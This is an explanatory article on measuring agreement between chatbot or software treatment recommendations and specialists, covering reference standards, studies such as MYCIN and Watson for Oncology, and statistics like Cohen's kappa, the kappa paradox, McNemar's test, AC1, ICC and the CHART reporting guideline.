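# Comparing chatbot and specialist treatment recommendations: agreement scores and therapeutic alternatives

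## What is being compared, and with whom

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recommend a treatment based on a description of a patient. To assess this advice, researchers often give a model cases that specialists have also judged and calculate an agreement score, or concordance. This is the share of cases in which two sources recommend the same treatment, under a stated rule for what counts as the same. Researchers tested older medical software this way decades before chatbots existed and met most of the same difficulties.

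*Assessing the role of advanced artificial intelligence as a tool* (2024) lists twenty patients with head and neck cancer. For the fifth, the hospital's tumor board (specialists from several fields who meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment) recommended surgery followed by radiotherapy and chemotherapy together. ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, recommended either radiotherapy and chemotherapy without surgery, or surgery followed by radiotherapy alone. It named six possible therapies in all.

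A strict count records this patient as a disagreement, but it doesn't show which recommendation, if either, was wrong. The board may have seen something in the scans that the written summary left out. The model may have missed a detail in the summary that called for chemotherapy. Both recommendations may also have been reasonable, and a board in another city might have agreed with the model. We can't determine which of these happened from the two recommendations alone, and studies differ mostly in what else they collect.

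### How each side reaches a recommendation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so a paragraph recommending surgery may take a hundred or more steps. The model learns these probabilities in training. *ChatGPT in precision medicine* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's earlier versions were trained on a very large body of internet text, then on curated examples of instructions and good responses, and then adjusted using people's feedback on their answers. Picking a token usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Newer systems can also search the web before they answer, but the input in these studies is still usually a written summary of the case.

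The specialist often has more to go on than the case summary, including an examination of the patient, the images themselves, a conversation about what the patient wants, and knowledge of what the hospital can supply and the patient can afford. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) gives some of the reasons a panel of cancer doctors in Bangkok preferred one treatment to another. The panel rejected a software program's choice of chemotherapy for a 75-year-old with lung cancer as too toxic at that age. For another lung cancer patient, the panel preferred the program's drug because it cost less than the one the doctors had chosen. Any case summary would give the patient's age, but it usually wouldn't give the price of a drug in Bangkok.

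Treatment recommendations are harder to check than most diagnoses. A biopsy, a culture or the later course of the illness will often show whether a diagnosis was right. But a patient receives one course of treatment, so nobody sees what the alternative would have done. Clinical trials report averages over groups, and many patients don't quite match the people studied in any trial.

*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four models from mid-2025 on 81 multiple-choice questions from the 2025 St. Gallen conference, where breast cancer specialists vote on treatments for which the evidence is unclear. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The models picked the experts' most popular answer 75 to 100 percent of the time when the experts were nearly unanimous, but less than half the time when the vote was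 badly split. An oncologist reviewed the mismatches and, on 14 of the questions, judged the models' reasoning sound and their choices acceptable. A low agreement score can therefore result from a poor model or from a question that divides the experts.

### The parts of a study

Every study of this kind needs a case, a prompt, a specific model version, a reference standard, raters and a score. Changing any of these can alter the result.

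The case is often a vignette, a short written description of a real or invented patient, and whoever writes it decides what information the model receives. The prompt is the instruction that goes with it. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT Assistance for Surgical Choices* (2025), a glaucoma study that used the old GPT-3.5, the researchers asked the model what type of surgery it would perform. When it gave a list, they asked which operation on the list it would prefer. Without that second question, they would have had to compare a list with a single operation.

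The choice of model matters as much. *ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and DeepSeek R1 in preoperative decision-making for thyroid surgery* (2025) compares the models with one team of surgeons on the same 123 patients. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the surgeons in 48 percent of cases and Gemini Advanced in 24 percent, so saying that "AI" agrees with surgeons half the time would mean very little here. For malignant nodules, Gemini's agreement was 7 percent. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (2026) is a good example of full reporting. It names each model, gives the dates when the researchers queried it, and explains that they uploaded the treatment guidelines in force in the year each patient was diagnosed.

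Raters decide whether two recommendations match, or how good each one is. Blinding means that raters aren't told whether a recommendation came from a model or a person. The score may be a percentage, an average on a Likert scale (an ordered rating, commonly from 1 for strongly disagree to 5 for strongly agree), or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, counted at least 137 studies of chatbot health advice from the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fewer than 40 percent reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. The group's checklist now includes these, along with the model version, the prompts themselves, the reference standard and whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. It does not apply to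 randomized trials or to studies that follow patients over time, which have separate reporting rules.

### Four reference standards

The reference standard is the decision researchers score the model against. The simplest is one specialist's decision. A single specialist is easy to recruit, but the score then depends on that person's training and habits. The glaucoma researchers used the operation recorded in each patient's file, and also asked three senior surgeons to read the same 30 summaries and make their own choices.

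A panel is a group of specialists who vote, as the St. Gallen panel does, or talk until they agree. Its answer depends less on any one member. But if the researchers keep only the majority's choice, their data won't show that, for example, a third of the panel wanted a different treatment.

Unlike most panels, a tumor board makes decisions for real patients, often with the scans on screen and someone in the room who has met the patient. Tumor boards are by far the most common standard of comparison in cancer research. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026), a review of 31 studies with 3,845 patients, found that 29 of the studies compared models with boards' actual decisions. The boards based those decisions on whatever they knew, including things that nobody wrote down for the model.

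The remaining standard is a guideline, which is a professional body's published treatment recommendations. It is the same for every reader, but it often allows several treatments, and no guideline covers every patient. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (2026) uses both a guideline and a board, which seems wise. When a board departs from the guideline because a patient is frail, a model that follows the guideline will be marked wrong if the board's decision is the standard, even though it is right by the guideline.

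### What "prospective" means

A retrospective study uses records that existed before it began, while a prospective study collects its data after it begins. A prospective study need not involve patients; a researcher could invent ten cases and then collect specialists' ratings of them. One evaluation of ChatGPT's advice on sialendoscopy, the inspection of the salivary ducts with a fine scope, is prospective in this sense, with experts answering questions about written scenarios.

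Suwanvecho and colleagues call the Bangkok study prospective, and the hospital's ethics board approved it in January 2019, but the patients had been treated between January 2017 and July 2018, so only the panel's ratings were new. A comparison with old records can't show whether a model's advice would have changed a decision. By contrast, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) covers 17 patients at a regular tumor board. The board decided first, then saw what two models recommended, and could still change its decision.

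Timing may matter less for the agreement score alone. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that in Thailand, average agreement with the program Watson for Oncology was 81 percent in retrospective cases and 80 percent in prospective ones. Agreement changed much more for some cancers, falling from 94 to 76 percent for rectal cancer and rising from 56 to 78 percent for cervical cancer.

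### MYCIN and the blinded experts

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN, a Stanford program that chose antibiotics. It applied medical knowledge that its builders had gathered from specialists, journals and patient records, and was not a language model. An earlier test had been hard to interpret, in part because it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

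For the new test, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment based on a written summary of each case. Together with the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote down what they would have prescribed and classified each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a uniform format, and the evaluators did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer.

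The evaluators judged MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 percent. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, the treatment actually given scored 57.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. MYCIN scored highest, but the best faculty specialist was two ratings behind, so the result is better evidence that the program matched the specialists than that it beat them.

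No prescriber scored above 65 percent, and one case helps explain why. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin, the same drug four of the eight evaluators had chosen. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice as not acceptable.

Yu and colleagues could also check whether each prescription would have worked, because the cause of each infection eventually became known. Few later studies have had such a check. Effectiveness against the organism turned out to be quite a different measure from approval by experts. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, but so did those of the faculty member whom the evaluators had rated lowest, at 42.5 percent. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they had relied on broad combinations. In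 eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The design is strong because everyone who prescribed for the test worked from the same summary, the evaluators were blind, and a different but reasonable treatment did not count as a mistake. It did not test how MYCIN would do on ordinary cases, since these ten were chosen to be hard, or whether doctors would follow its advice or patients would benefit from it.

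### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, in commercial use from 2015, brought the agreement score into cancer care on a much larger scale. Cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York helped train it. For each patient, it labelled treatments as "recommended", "for consideration" or "not recommended".

The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), compared the program's recommendations with those of the tumor board at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. It reported 93 percent agreement on 638 breast cancers, counting a match if the board's treatment appeared under either of the program's categories "recommended" or "for consideration".

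Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, questioned that figure. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave its recommendations in 2016. To allow for new drugs and guidelines, the board reviewed the cases in which the two had differed. It did not review the cases in which they had agreed, though it might have changed some of those decisions too, so the score could only rise or stay the same. Before the second review, the score was 73 percent, and Watson actually recommended the board's treatment in just 46 percent of cases. The figures of 46, 73 and 93 percent therefore all describe the same program and the same patients. Coiera also pointed out that two oncology fellows had read the records and entered the data by hand, which may have been the harder part of the job.

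The definition of a match had a similar effect on scores in other studies. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had full data on 1,738 patients from seven studies. The doctors' choice was among Watson's recommended treatments for 55 percent of these patients, and the figure rose to 84 percent when treatments "for consideration" were included. Local practice also affected agreement. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found agreement for 121 of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer in Beijing, and the score depended partly on how alternative drugs such as icotinib were counted.

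*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), an article by the medical news site STAT based on internal IBM presentations from 2017, reports that one or two doctors for each type of cancer had trained Watson on invented patients. If so, the Bengaluru score largely measured how far an Indian tumor board shared the preferences of a few doctors in New York. One presentation, given by the IBM executive Andrew Norden, a co-author of the Bengaluru paper, described the agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". IBM responded that it had kept improving the software based on feedback. The documents did not mention harm to any patient.

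The Bangkok study, several of whose authors worked for IBM, fixed one of the main faults by returning to blinded rating. Suwanvecho and colleagues paired Watson's recommended treatment with the one the patient had received, for 313 pairs, and hid the source of each from the panel whenever the two differed. The panel found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctors' in 47. It rejected both in 28 pairs and only the doctors' in 19. An ordinary agreement study would have counted those 19 against Watson. But the panel members worked at the same hospital as the doctors and judged acceptability by that hospital's practice, so they could still reject a treatment that was standard in another country.

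## How agreement is scored

An agreement score turns a set of paired decisions into one number. Researchers use several formulas, which can give very different scores for the same patients. Suppose a model and a tumor board each decide which of 100 patients should have radiotherapy after brain tumor surgery.

| | Board: radiotherapy | Board: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: radiotherapy** | 45 | 10 | 55 |
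| **Model: none** | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model and the board agree on 85 patients. For 10 patients only the model recommends radiotherapy, and for 5 patients only the board does.

### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement is the number of matching recommendations divided by the number of cases compared. It was 85 percent in *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* (2026). As with Watson for Oncology, the figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as a match. A blinded reviewer sorted every recommendation into one of four strategies: surgery, treatment before surgery, palliative drug treatment or further tests. Two recommendations matched if they fell under the same strategy. A stricter rule that also compared the drugs could have lowered the score but not raised it.

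*Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (Tini, Novi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, would recommend radiotherapy for 101 patients at an Italian hospital. The model's yes or no matched the tumor board's in 76 percent of cases. But in a third of the 45 cases where both the model and a human expert recommended radiotherapy, the model chose a different area to irradiate.

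An agreement score also depends on how many cases are counted. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues (2025) asked six chatbots from 2024 nine questions about back pain that spreads to the leg, and compared the answers with clinical guidelines. They give Gemini's match rate as 63 percent, or five of eight, because they left out a question about cannabis that Gemini did not answer. If that counts as a miss, the rate is five of nine, or 56 percent.

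The percentage is also very uncertain when there are few cases. Tini and colleagues report the model's best agreement, 91 percent, for the most complex patients, but that figure comes from 10 of 11 cases. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from 59 percent to almost 100 percent.

### Cohen's kappa

Two sources that paid no attention to the patients would still agree now and then. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two coins, which show the same side in about half of all double tosses. Cohen's kappa removes this share:

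kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from the totals in the table. The model recommends radiotherapy for 55 percent of patients and the board for 50 percent. If the two decisions were unrelated, both would recommend it for 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5 percent of patients, and neither would for 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5 percent. Expected chance agreement is therefore 50 percent. With observed agreement of 85 percent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

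Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary.

Kappa can never be higher than the percentage agreement it comes from, because subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below one makes the fraction smaller. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o fully matched the board in 55 of 98 cases, or 56 percent, with a kappa of 0.61. The two figures must therefore use different definitions of a match. The kappa may also count the 23 correct but incomplete answers as matches, which would raise agreement to 80 percent.

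Correcting for chance can give different scores to chatbots that match the guidelines equally often. In the back pain study, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Claude each matched the guidelines on three of nine questions, but their kappas were 0.13, 0.11 and 0.16. The reviewers had graded every answer as "should do", "could do", "do not do" or "uncertain". Four of Claude's answers were graded "uncertain", but none of the nine guideline recommendations were. Those four answers couldn't match even by chance, which lowered Claude's expected chance agreement and made its kappa slightly higher.

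### The direction of disagreements

McNemar's test helps show whether a model recommends too much treatment or too little, which percentage agreement and kappa do not measure. It uses only the disagreements and tests whether they lean one way more than chance would explain. If only the model recommends the treatment for b patients and only the board recommends it for c patients, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). In the example, this is (10 − 5)² / 15 = 1.67. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the table is weak evidence that the model overtreats.

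Tini and colleagues had a clearer result. In 18 of the 24 disagreements with the board, only the model recommended radiotherapy. This gives a statistic of 6, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 1.4 percent of the time. They concluded that the model was biased toward overtreatment. For the simpler cases, however, they compared the model with a guideline instead of the board, and in all 14 disagreements the model had failed to recommend radiotherapy. The two results are compatible because the board often left out radiotherapy that the guideline advised. The direction of a bias therefore depends on the reference standard. The test also does not measure how many disagreements there are, so the statistic would be zero if 30 patients fell on each side.

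Sensitivity and specificity, two measures from diagnostic testing, separate the two kinds of disagreement. Here they take the specialist board's decision as the truth, so every disagreement counts as the model's error. Sensitivity is the share of patients the board treated for whom the model also recommends treatment, here 45 of 50, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of untreated patients for whom the model also recommends no treatment, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. If we took the model's recommendations as the truth instead, the board's sensitivity would be 45 of 55, or 82 percent. Percentage agreement and kappa stay the same whichever source counts as the truth.

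Each of these measures uses only part of the sample, so it can be based on very few patients. For patients of intermediate complexity, Tini and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.7 percent, which corresponds to six of seven patients. Their confidence interval of 72 to 99 percent is much too narrow for a group that small; the exact interval runs from 42 percent to almost 100 percent.

### When one treatment is common

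In a variation of this example, radiotherapy is the usual treatment, and 35 of the 40 patients for whom neither source recommended it move to the group for whom both did. The disagreements do not change.

| | Board: radiotherapy | Board: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: radiotherapy** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Model: none** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Agreement is still 85 percent, but chance agreement has risen to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32, less than half its earlier value.

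Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) worked through this table and a more extreme one in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. In the more extreme table, two raters both answer yes 90 times, disagree five times in each direction and never both answer no. They agree 90 percent of the time, but kappa is −0.05. Kowalska and colleagues found a real case among dogs. Two eye specialists judging whether the dogs' eyes met a breeding standard agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88 percent), but kappa was just 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers kept the seven disagreements but split the agreements almost evenly between pass and fail, kappa rose to 0.77. In the simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect became evident once more than about 60 percent of cases belonged to one category.

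Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low value seems to be only partly a fault of the formula, though some treat it as one. In the first table, the model agreed with the board on 40 of the 50 patients whom the board would not irradiate, compared with only 5 of 15 in the second. For finding the few patients who can do without radiotherapy, the model is much less useful in the second case, and percentage agreement doesn't reflect this difference.

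A program that recommended radiotherapy for every patient, regardless of the case, would agree with the board 85 percent of the time in the second group, the same rate as the model.

| | Model, treatment given to half | Model, treatment common | "Always radiotherapy", treatment common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
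| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Specificity | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| Disagreements, more treatment : less | 10 : 5 | 10 : 5 | 15 : 0 |

Two of the measures in the table are often used to correct for the paradox. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it is percentage agreement on a different scale. It can make agreement look much better than kappa does. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared two kinds of hospital record for 32 medical conditions, most of them uncommon, and found kappas from 0.20 to 0.83 but PABAK values from 0.72 to 0.99.

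Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two sources' shares of yes answers. In the second table π is 0.875, so chance agreement is 22 percent, compared with 78 percent under kappa. The paradox barely affects AC1, but the program that ignores the patient still scores higher than the model, 0.83 to 0.81. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's own B-statistic, but the program also scores higher on it, 0.85 to 0.82. None of these replacements prevents a model from scoring well by always naming the most common treatment.

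Kappa distinguishes the second table from the indiscriminate program, and so does reporting agreement on each answer separately. Positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of patients for whom both sources recommend treatment, and b and c are the numbers for whom only one source does. Negative agreement replaces a with the number for whom neither source recommends treatment. Positive and negative agreement are 91 and 40 percent in the second table, and 92 and 0 percent for the indiscriminate program.

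The percentages that Tini and colleagues report for their simpler cases imply that the guideline recommended radiotherapy for 52 of 60 patients. GPT-4 recommended it for 38 of those 52 and for none of the other eight, which gives 77 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Recommending radiotherapy to everyone would have given 87 percent agreement and a kappa of zero. No agreement score can determine whether it is worse to leave 14 patients without an indicated treatment, as GPT-4's recommendations would, or to give eight patients an unnecessary one.

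### The largest possible kappa

For a yes-or-no decision, the number of disagreements and their split set an upper limit on kappa. Let D be the share of patients on whom the two sources disagree. Observed agreement is then 1 − D, and the formula becomes:

kappa = 1 − D / (1 − chance agreement)

With D fixed, kappa is largest when chance agreement is smallest. Let p be the model's share of yes answers and q the board's. Their difference, B = p − q, is also fixed, because it equals (b − c) / N, where N is the number of patients. Chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to:

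chance agreement = ½ [1 − B² + (1 − p − q)²]

The last term can't be negative, so chance agreement is smallest when p + q = 1. This happens when the patients for whom both sources answer yes are as many as those for whom both answer no. Chance agreement is then ½(1 − B²), and:

largest kappa = 1 − 2D / (1 + B²)

One of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables has 100 cases, with 60 agreements split evenly between the two categories and 40 disagreements, 30 in one direction and 10 in the other. The formula gives 1 − 0.80 / 1.04 = 0.23, which matches the value they report. For the first radiotherapy table the limit is 0.70, and the model's score is almost that high.

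Tini and colleagues report a kappa of 0.606 between GPT-4 and the tumor board and describe it as substantial agreement. But the two disagreed on 24 of 101 patients, 18 in one direction and 6 in the other, so kappa can't exceed 0.53. Even if all 24 disagreements had gone the same way, the limit would be 0.55. Either one of the published figures is wrong or the kappa measures agreement on something other than the yes-or-no decision. The kappa of 0.42 for the simpler cases can be reproduced exactly from the implied counts.

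Kowalska and colleagues describe a different limit, the highest kappa possible given each source's totals. In the second radiotherapy table, the model recommends treatment for 90 patients and the board for 85, so they could agree on at most 95 patients, and kappa could be at most 0.77. If the actual kappa is far below that limit, the two sources often disagree about which patients to treat, not just how many.

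### Degrees of treatment and several raters

Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally. In the back pain study, the guidelines graded exercise as "could do", while all six chatbots' answers were "should do". That mismatch counted as much as when ChatGPT-3.5 and Perplexity graded electrotherapy as "could do", although the guidelines advise against it.

Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

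weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers give the weights. Suppose a board recommends no radiotherapy for 30 patients, a short course for 40 and a full course for 30. Two models each recommend the three options in the same proportions, and each disagrees with the board on 20 patients. The first model's disagreements are all one step apart, while the second's are all between no radiotherapy and a full course. Both models have a plain kappa of 0.70. If the weights grow in proportion to the distance between options, their weighted kappas are 0.76 and 0.52. If the weights grow with the square of the distance, which is also common, the values are 0.83 and 0.33. A weighted kappa also needs options with a natural order, which surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy don't have.

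Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for more than two raters. It takes the share of agreeing pairs of raters in each case, averages this over all cases, and estimates chance agreement from the pooled votes. If three specialists are unanimous on 70 patients and split two to one on 30, the average is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 80 percent, because one pair in three agrees when the vote splits. Fleiss' kappa is then 0.60 if half of all votes are for radiotherapy, but only 0.22 if 85 percent are, so the paradox affects groups too. AC1 also works for several raters and would be 0.60 with half the votes for radiotherapy and 0.73 with 85 percent. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

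Fleiss' kappa treats all raters as interchangeable, so it is a poor way to compare a model with a panel. If the model joins three specialists as a fourth rater, three of the six pairs contain only specialists, and agreement within those pairs can raise the score even when the model disagrees with all three specialists.

Kappa can measure agreement between the raters who grade a chatbot's answers or between the chatbot and the guidelines or specialists, so readers should also check which is reported. Rossettini and colleagues report kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 between the two reviewers who graded the chatbots' answers, far higher than those between the chatbots and the guidelines. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions*, two raters judged the plans for 102 patients very similarly, but agreement between the model and the board was low. A high kappa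 between raters means that the scoring is repeatable, even if the model scores badly.

### Ratings on a scale

Many studies ask specialists to rate each recommendation instead of using matching. In *Exploring the potential of Chat-GPT as a supportive tool*, Chiesa-Estomba, Lechien and colleagues (2023) had ten specialists rate answers about salivary gland problems on a Likert scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, averaged 3.4 and human experts averaged 4.1.

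The mean score of 3.4 is 60 percent of the way up the scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Dividing 3.4 by 5 would give 68 percent, but by that method an answer that every specialist strongly rejected would score 20 percent. The 60 percent figure is not a share of cases or specialists, because the mean combines how many specialists approved with how strongly they approved.

If each of the ten specialists gave one overall rating to ChatGPT's answers, only one set of ratings fits the published mean of 3.4, range and standard deviation of 0.69: five ratings of 4, four of 3 and one of 2. Half of the specialists would then have agreed with ChatGPT's answers, four would have been neutral and one would have disagreed. By the same reasoning, nine of the ten would have agreed or strongly agreed with the human experts' answers. The difference looks much larger as 50 versus 90 percent agreement than as mean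 scores of 3.4 and 4.1.

Averaging can also hide disagreement among raters. In *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model in multidisciplinary tumor board decision prediction*, Erdat, Yalçıner and colleagues (2025) had three raters score each case on a four-point scale and singled out the cases with a mean of 2 or less. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 have a mean of 2, but so do ratings of 1, 1 and 4, where one rater was fully satisfied.

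The intraclass correlation measures how closely raters agree when they give numbers. It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the cases:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Suppose one specialist rates four recommendations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a colleague rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same rating, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.77, because the variance between cases is 1.67, the variance between raters is 0.50 and there is no residual variance. Another version, which measures consistency, leaves out the variance between raters and gives a perfect 1. The version for the average of several raters is usually higher than the one for a single rater, so an "ICC of 0.8" is ambiguous unless the version is stated. The ICC also has its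 own form of the kappa paradox, because if nearly every recommendation deserves a 4, the cases barely vary, and small differences between raters are enough to make the ICC low.

Cronbach's alpha often appears beside these measures but answers a different question. It shows whether the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

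Here k is the number of items. Alpha can be calculated from one person's completed questionnaires, so it can't show whether two people would fill them in alike. Treating raters as items doesn't help much, because alpha is exactly 1 for the two specialists above, who never gave the same rating.

### The Artificial Intelligence Performance Instrument

Some researchers add several ratings together. The best-known instrument that does this is the Artificial Intelligence Performance Instrument (AIPI). Lechien, Maniaci and colleagues developed it for ear, nose and throat medicine and described it in *Validity and reliability of an instrument evaluating the performance of intelligent chatbot* (2023). It has nine items and a maximum score of 20. Raters judge whether the chatbot took account of the patient's history, symptoms and examination, and then score its diagnoses, management plan, proposed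 tests and treatment. The paper gives maximum sub-scores of 6, 7, 5 and 3, which add up to 21 rather than 20, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Treatment is worth at most three points, so an answer with poor treatment advice can still get a respectable total. For 45 patients in Belgium, ChatGPT averaged 13.3 points and the specialist averaged 17.8. ChatGPT earned 5.3 of 6 points for taking account of information the researchers gave it. But both judges considered its treatment "pertinent and necessary" in only 10 of the 45 cases, and most of its answers mixed suitable and unsuitable treatments.

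Lechien and colleagues describe the instrument as valid and reliable, in part because Cronbach's alpha was 0.75. But the two judges' total scores had a correlation of only 0.54. Their scores on the treatment item alone had a correlation of 0.95, and were also more consistent than the total scores when the judges rescored the same answers a week later. The treatment item therefore looks like the better measure for a study of treatment advice. The test's independence was also limited because Lechien, who helped design the instrument, was both the specialist who had seen the patients and one of the two judges.

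AIPI no longer always refers to the same measurement, so scores from the following studies can't be compared with each other. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, which compares ChatGPT 5.0 and Gemini 3.0 on 50 ear cases, groups the scoring into three areas and labels totals of 11 to 15 "moderate" and 16 to 20 "high". *Artificial Intelligence in Rhinoplasty Recovery* calls AIPI the "AI-based Integrated Physician Index" and applies it to questions that patients ask after nose surgery.

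### What CHART asks for

The reporting guideline CHART is short for Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. According to *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, 531 people rated possible items in two rounds, and a panel of 48 then settled on 12 items with 39 parts. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines, lists six journals that published CHART simultaneously in 2025.

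Besides the items already mentioned, such as the model version and the date of the queries, CHART asks researchers to state:

- where they queried the chatbot, and whether each prompt had its own chat
- the chatbot's full responses
- how many people evaluated the responses and who they were
- how they decided on the sample size
- which measures they used, and any test of whether the chatbot repeats its answers
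- how each response that departed from the reference standard differed from it
- whether they looked for harmful, biased or misleading responses

The last two requirements restore much of the information that an agreement score leaves out, because a study that reports 76 percent agreement must also explain the other 24 percent to meet them.

CHART does not recommend any particular statistic, though. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026) follows the guideline and uses eight measures, from safety and empathy to readability. CHART is also not a tool for judging study quality, so a study can report everything on the list and still have a weak design. No established tool of that kind exists for this research, so *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* introduces its own, which covers ten areas, including blinding, repeated queries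 and the severity of errors.

The checklist also doesn't explicitly list the table of paired decisions. For a yes-or-no question, that table contains only four numbers. Readers can use them to calculate every two-source measure described here, compare the model with a program that always recommends the most common treatment, and identify impossible published kappas.

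## How far specialists agree with each other, and models with themselves

If two specialists recommend different treatments for the same patient, a model that names one treatment can match at most one of them. The best possible agreement score falls as specialists differ more often, so a score of 75 percent might be poor in one field and close to the maximum in another. A model that gives different answers to the same case also can't match a fixed reference standard every time.

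### Specialists judging the same cases

In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026) wrote 40 fictional scenarios about people choosing between clear aligners and fixed braces. Three orthodontists independently picked one of five answers for each: aligners, fixed braces, either, an examination first, or advanced or surgical assessment. All three agreed on 17 scenarios and split two to one on the other 23. On average, two orthodontists agreed 62 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.49. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for one pair but 0.49 and 0.28 for the two pairs that included the third orthodontist. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from that person.

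A model could match at most 97 of the 120 individual judgments, or 81 percent. It could match all three orthodontists on the 17 unanimous scenarios (51 matches), but no more than two of them on each of the other 23 (46 matches).

ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Thinking in May 2026, matched 89 of the specialists' 120 individual answers. It gave the majority's answer in 33 of the 40 scenarios (82.5 percent), including all 17 unanimous ones. In the 23 split scenarios, it matched the majority 16 times and the dissenter six times, and once gave an answer that none of the three specialists had chosen. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an answer that none of them had chosen in 19 scenarios.

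Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan then used the dissenter's answer as the reference standard in every scenario where the panel split. ChatGPT's score fell to 57.5 percent, Gemini's rose from 37.5 to 42.5 percent, and the differences between the four chatbots tested were no longer statistically significant. The test is harsh because it treats the minority as right every time, but it shows how much a ranking of models can depend on who sits on the panel.

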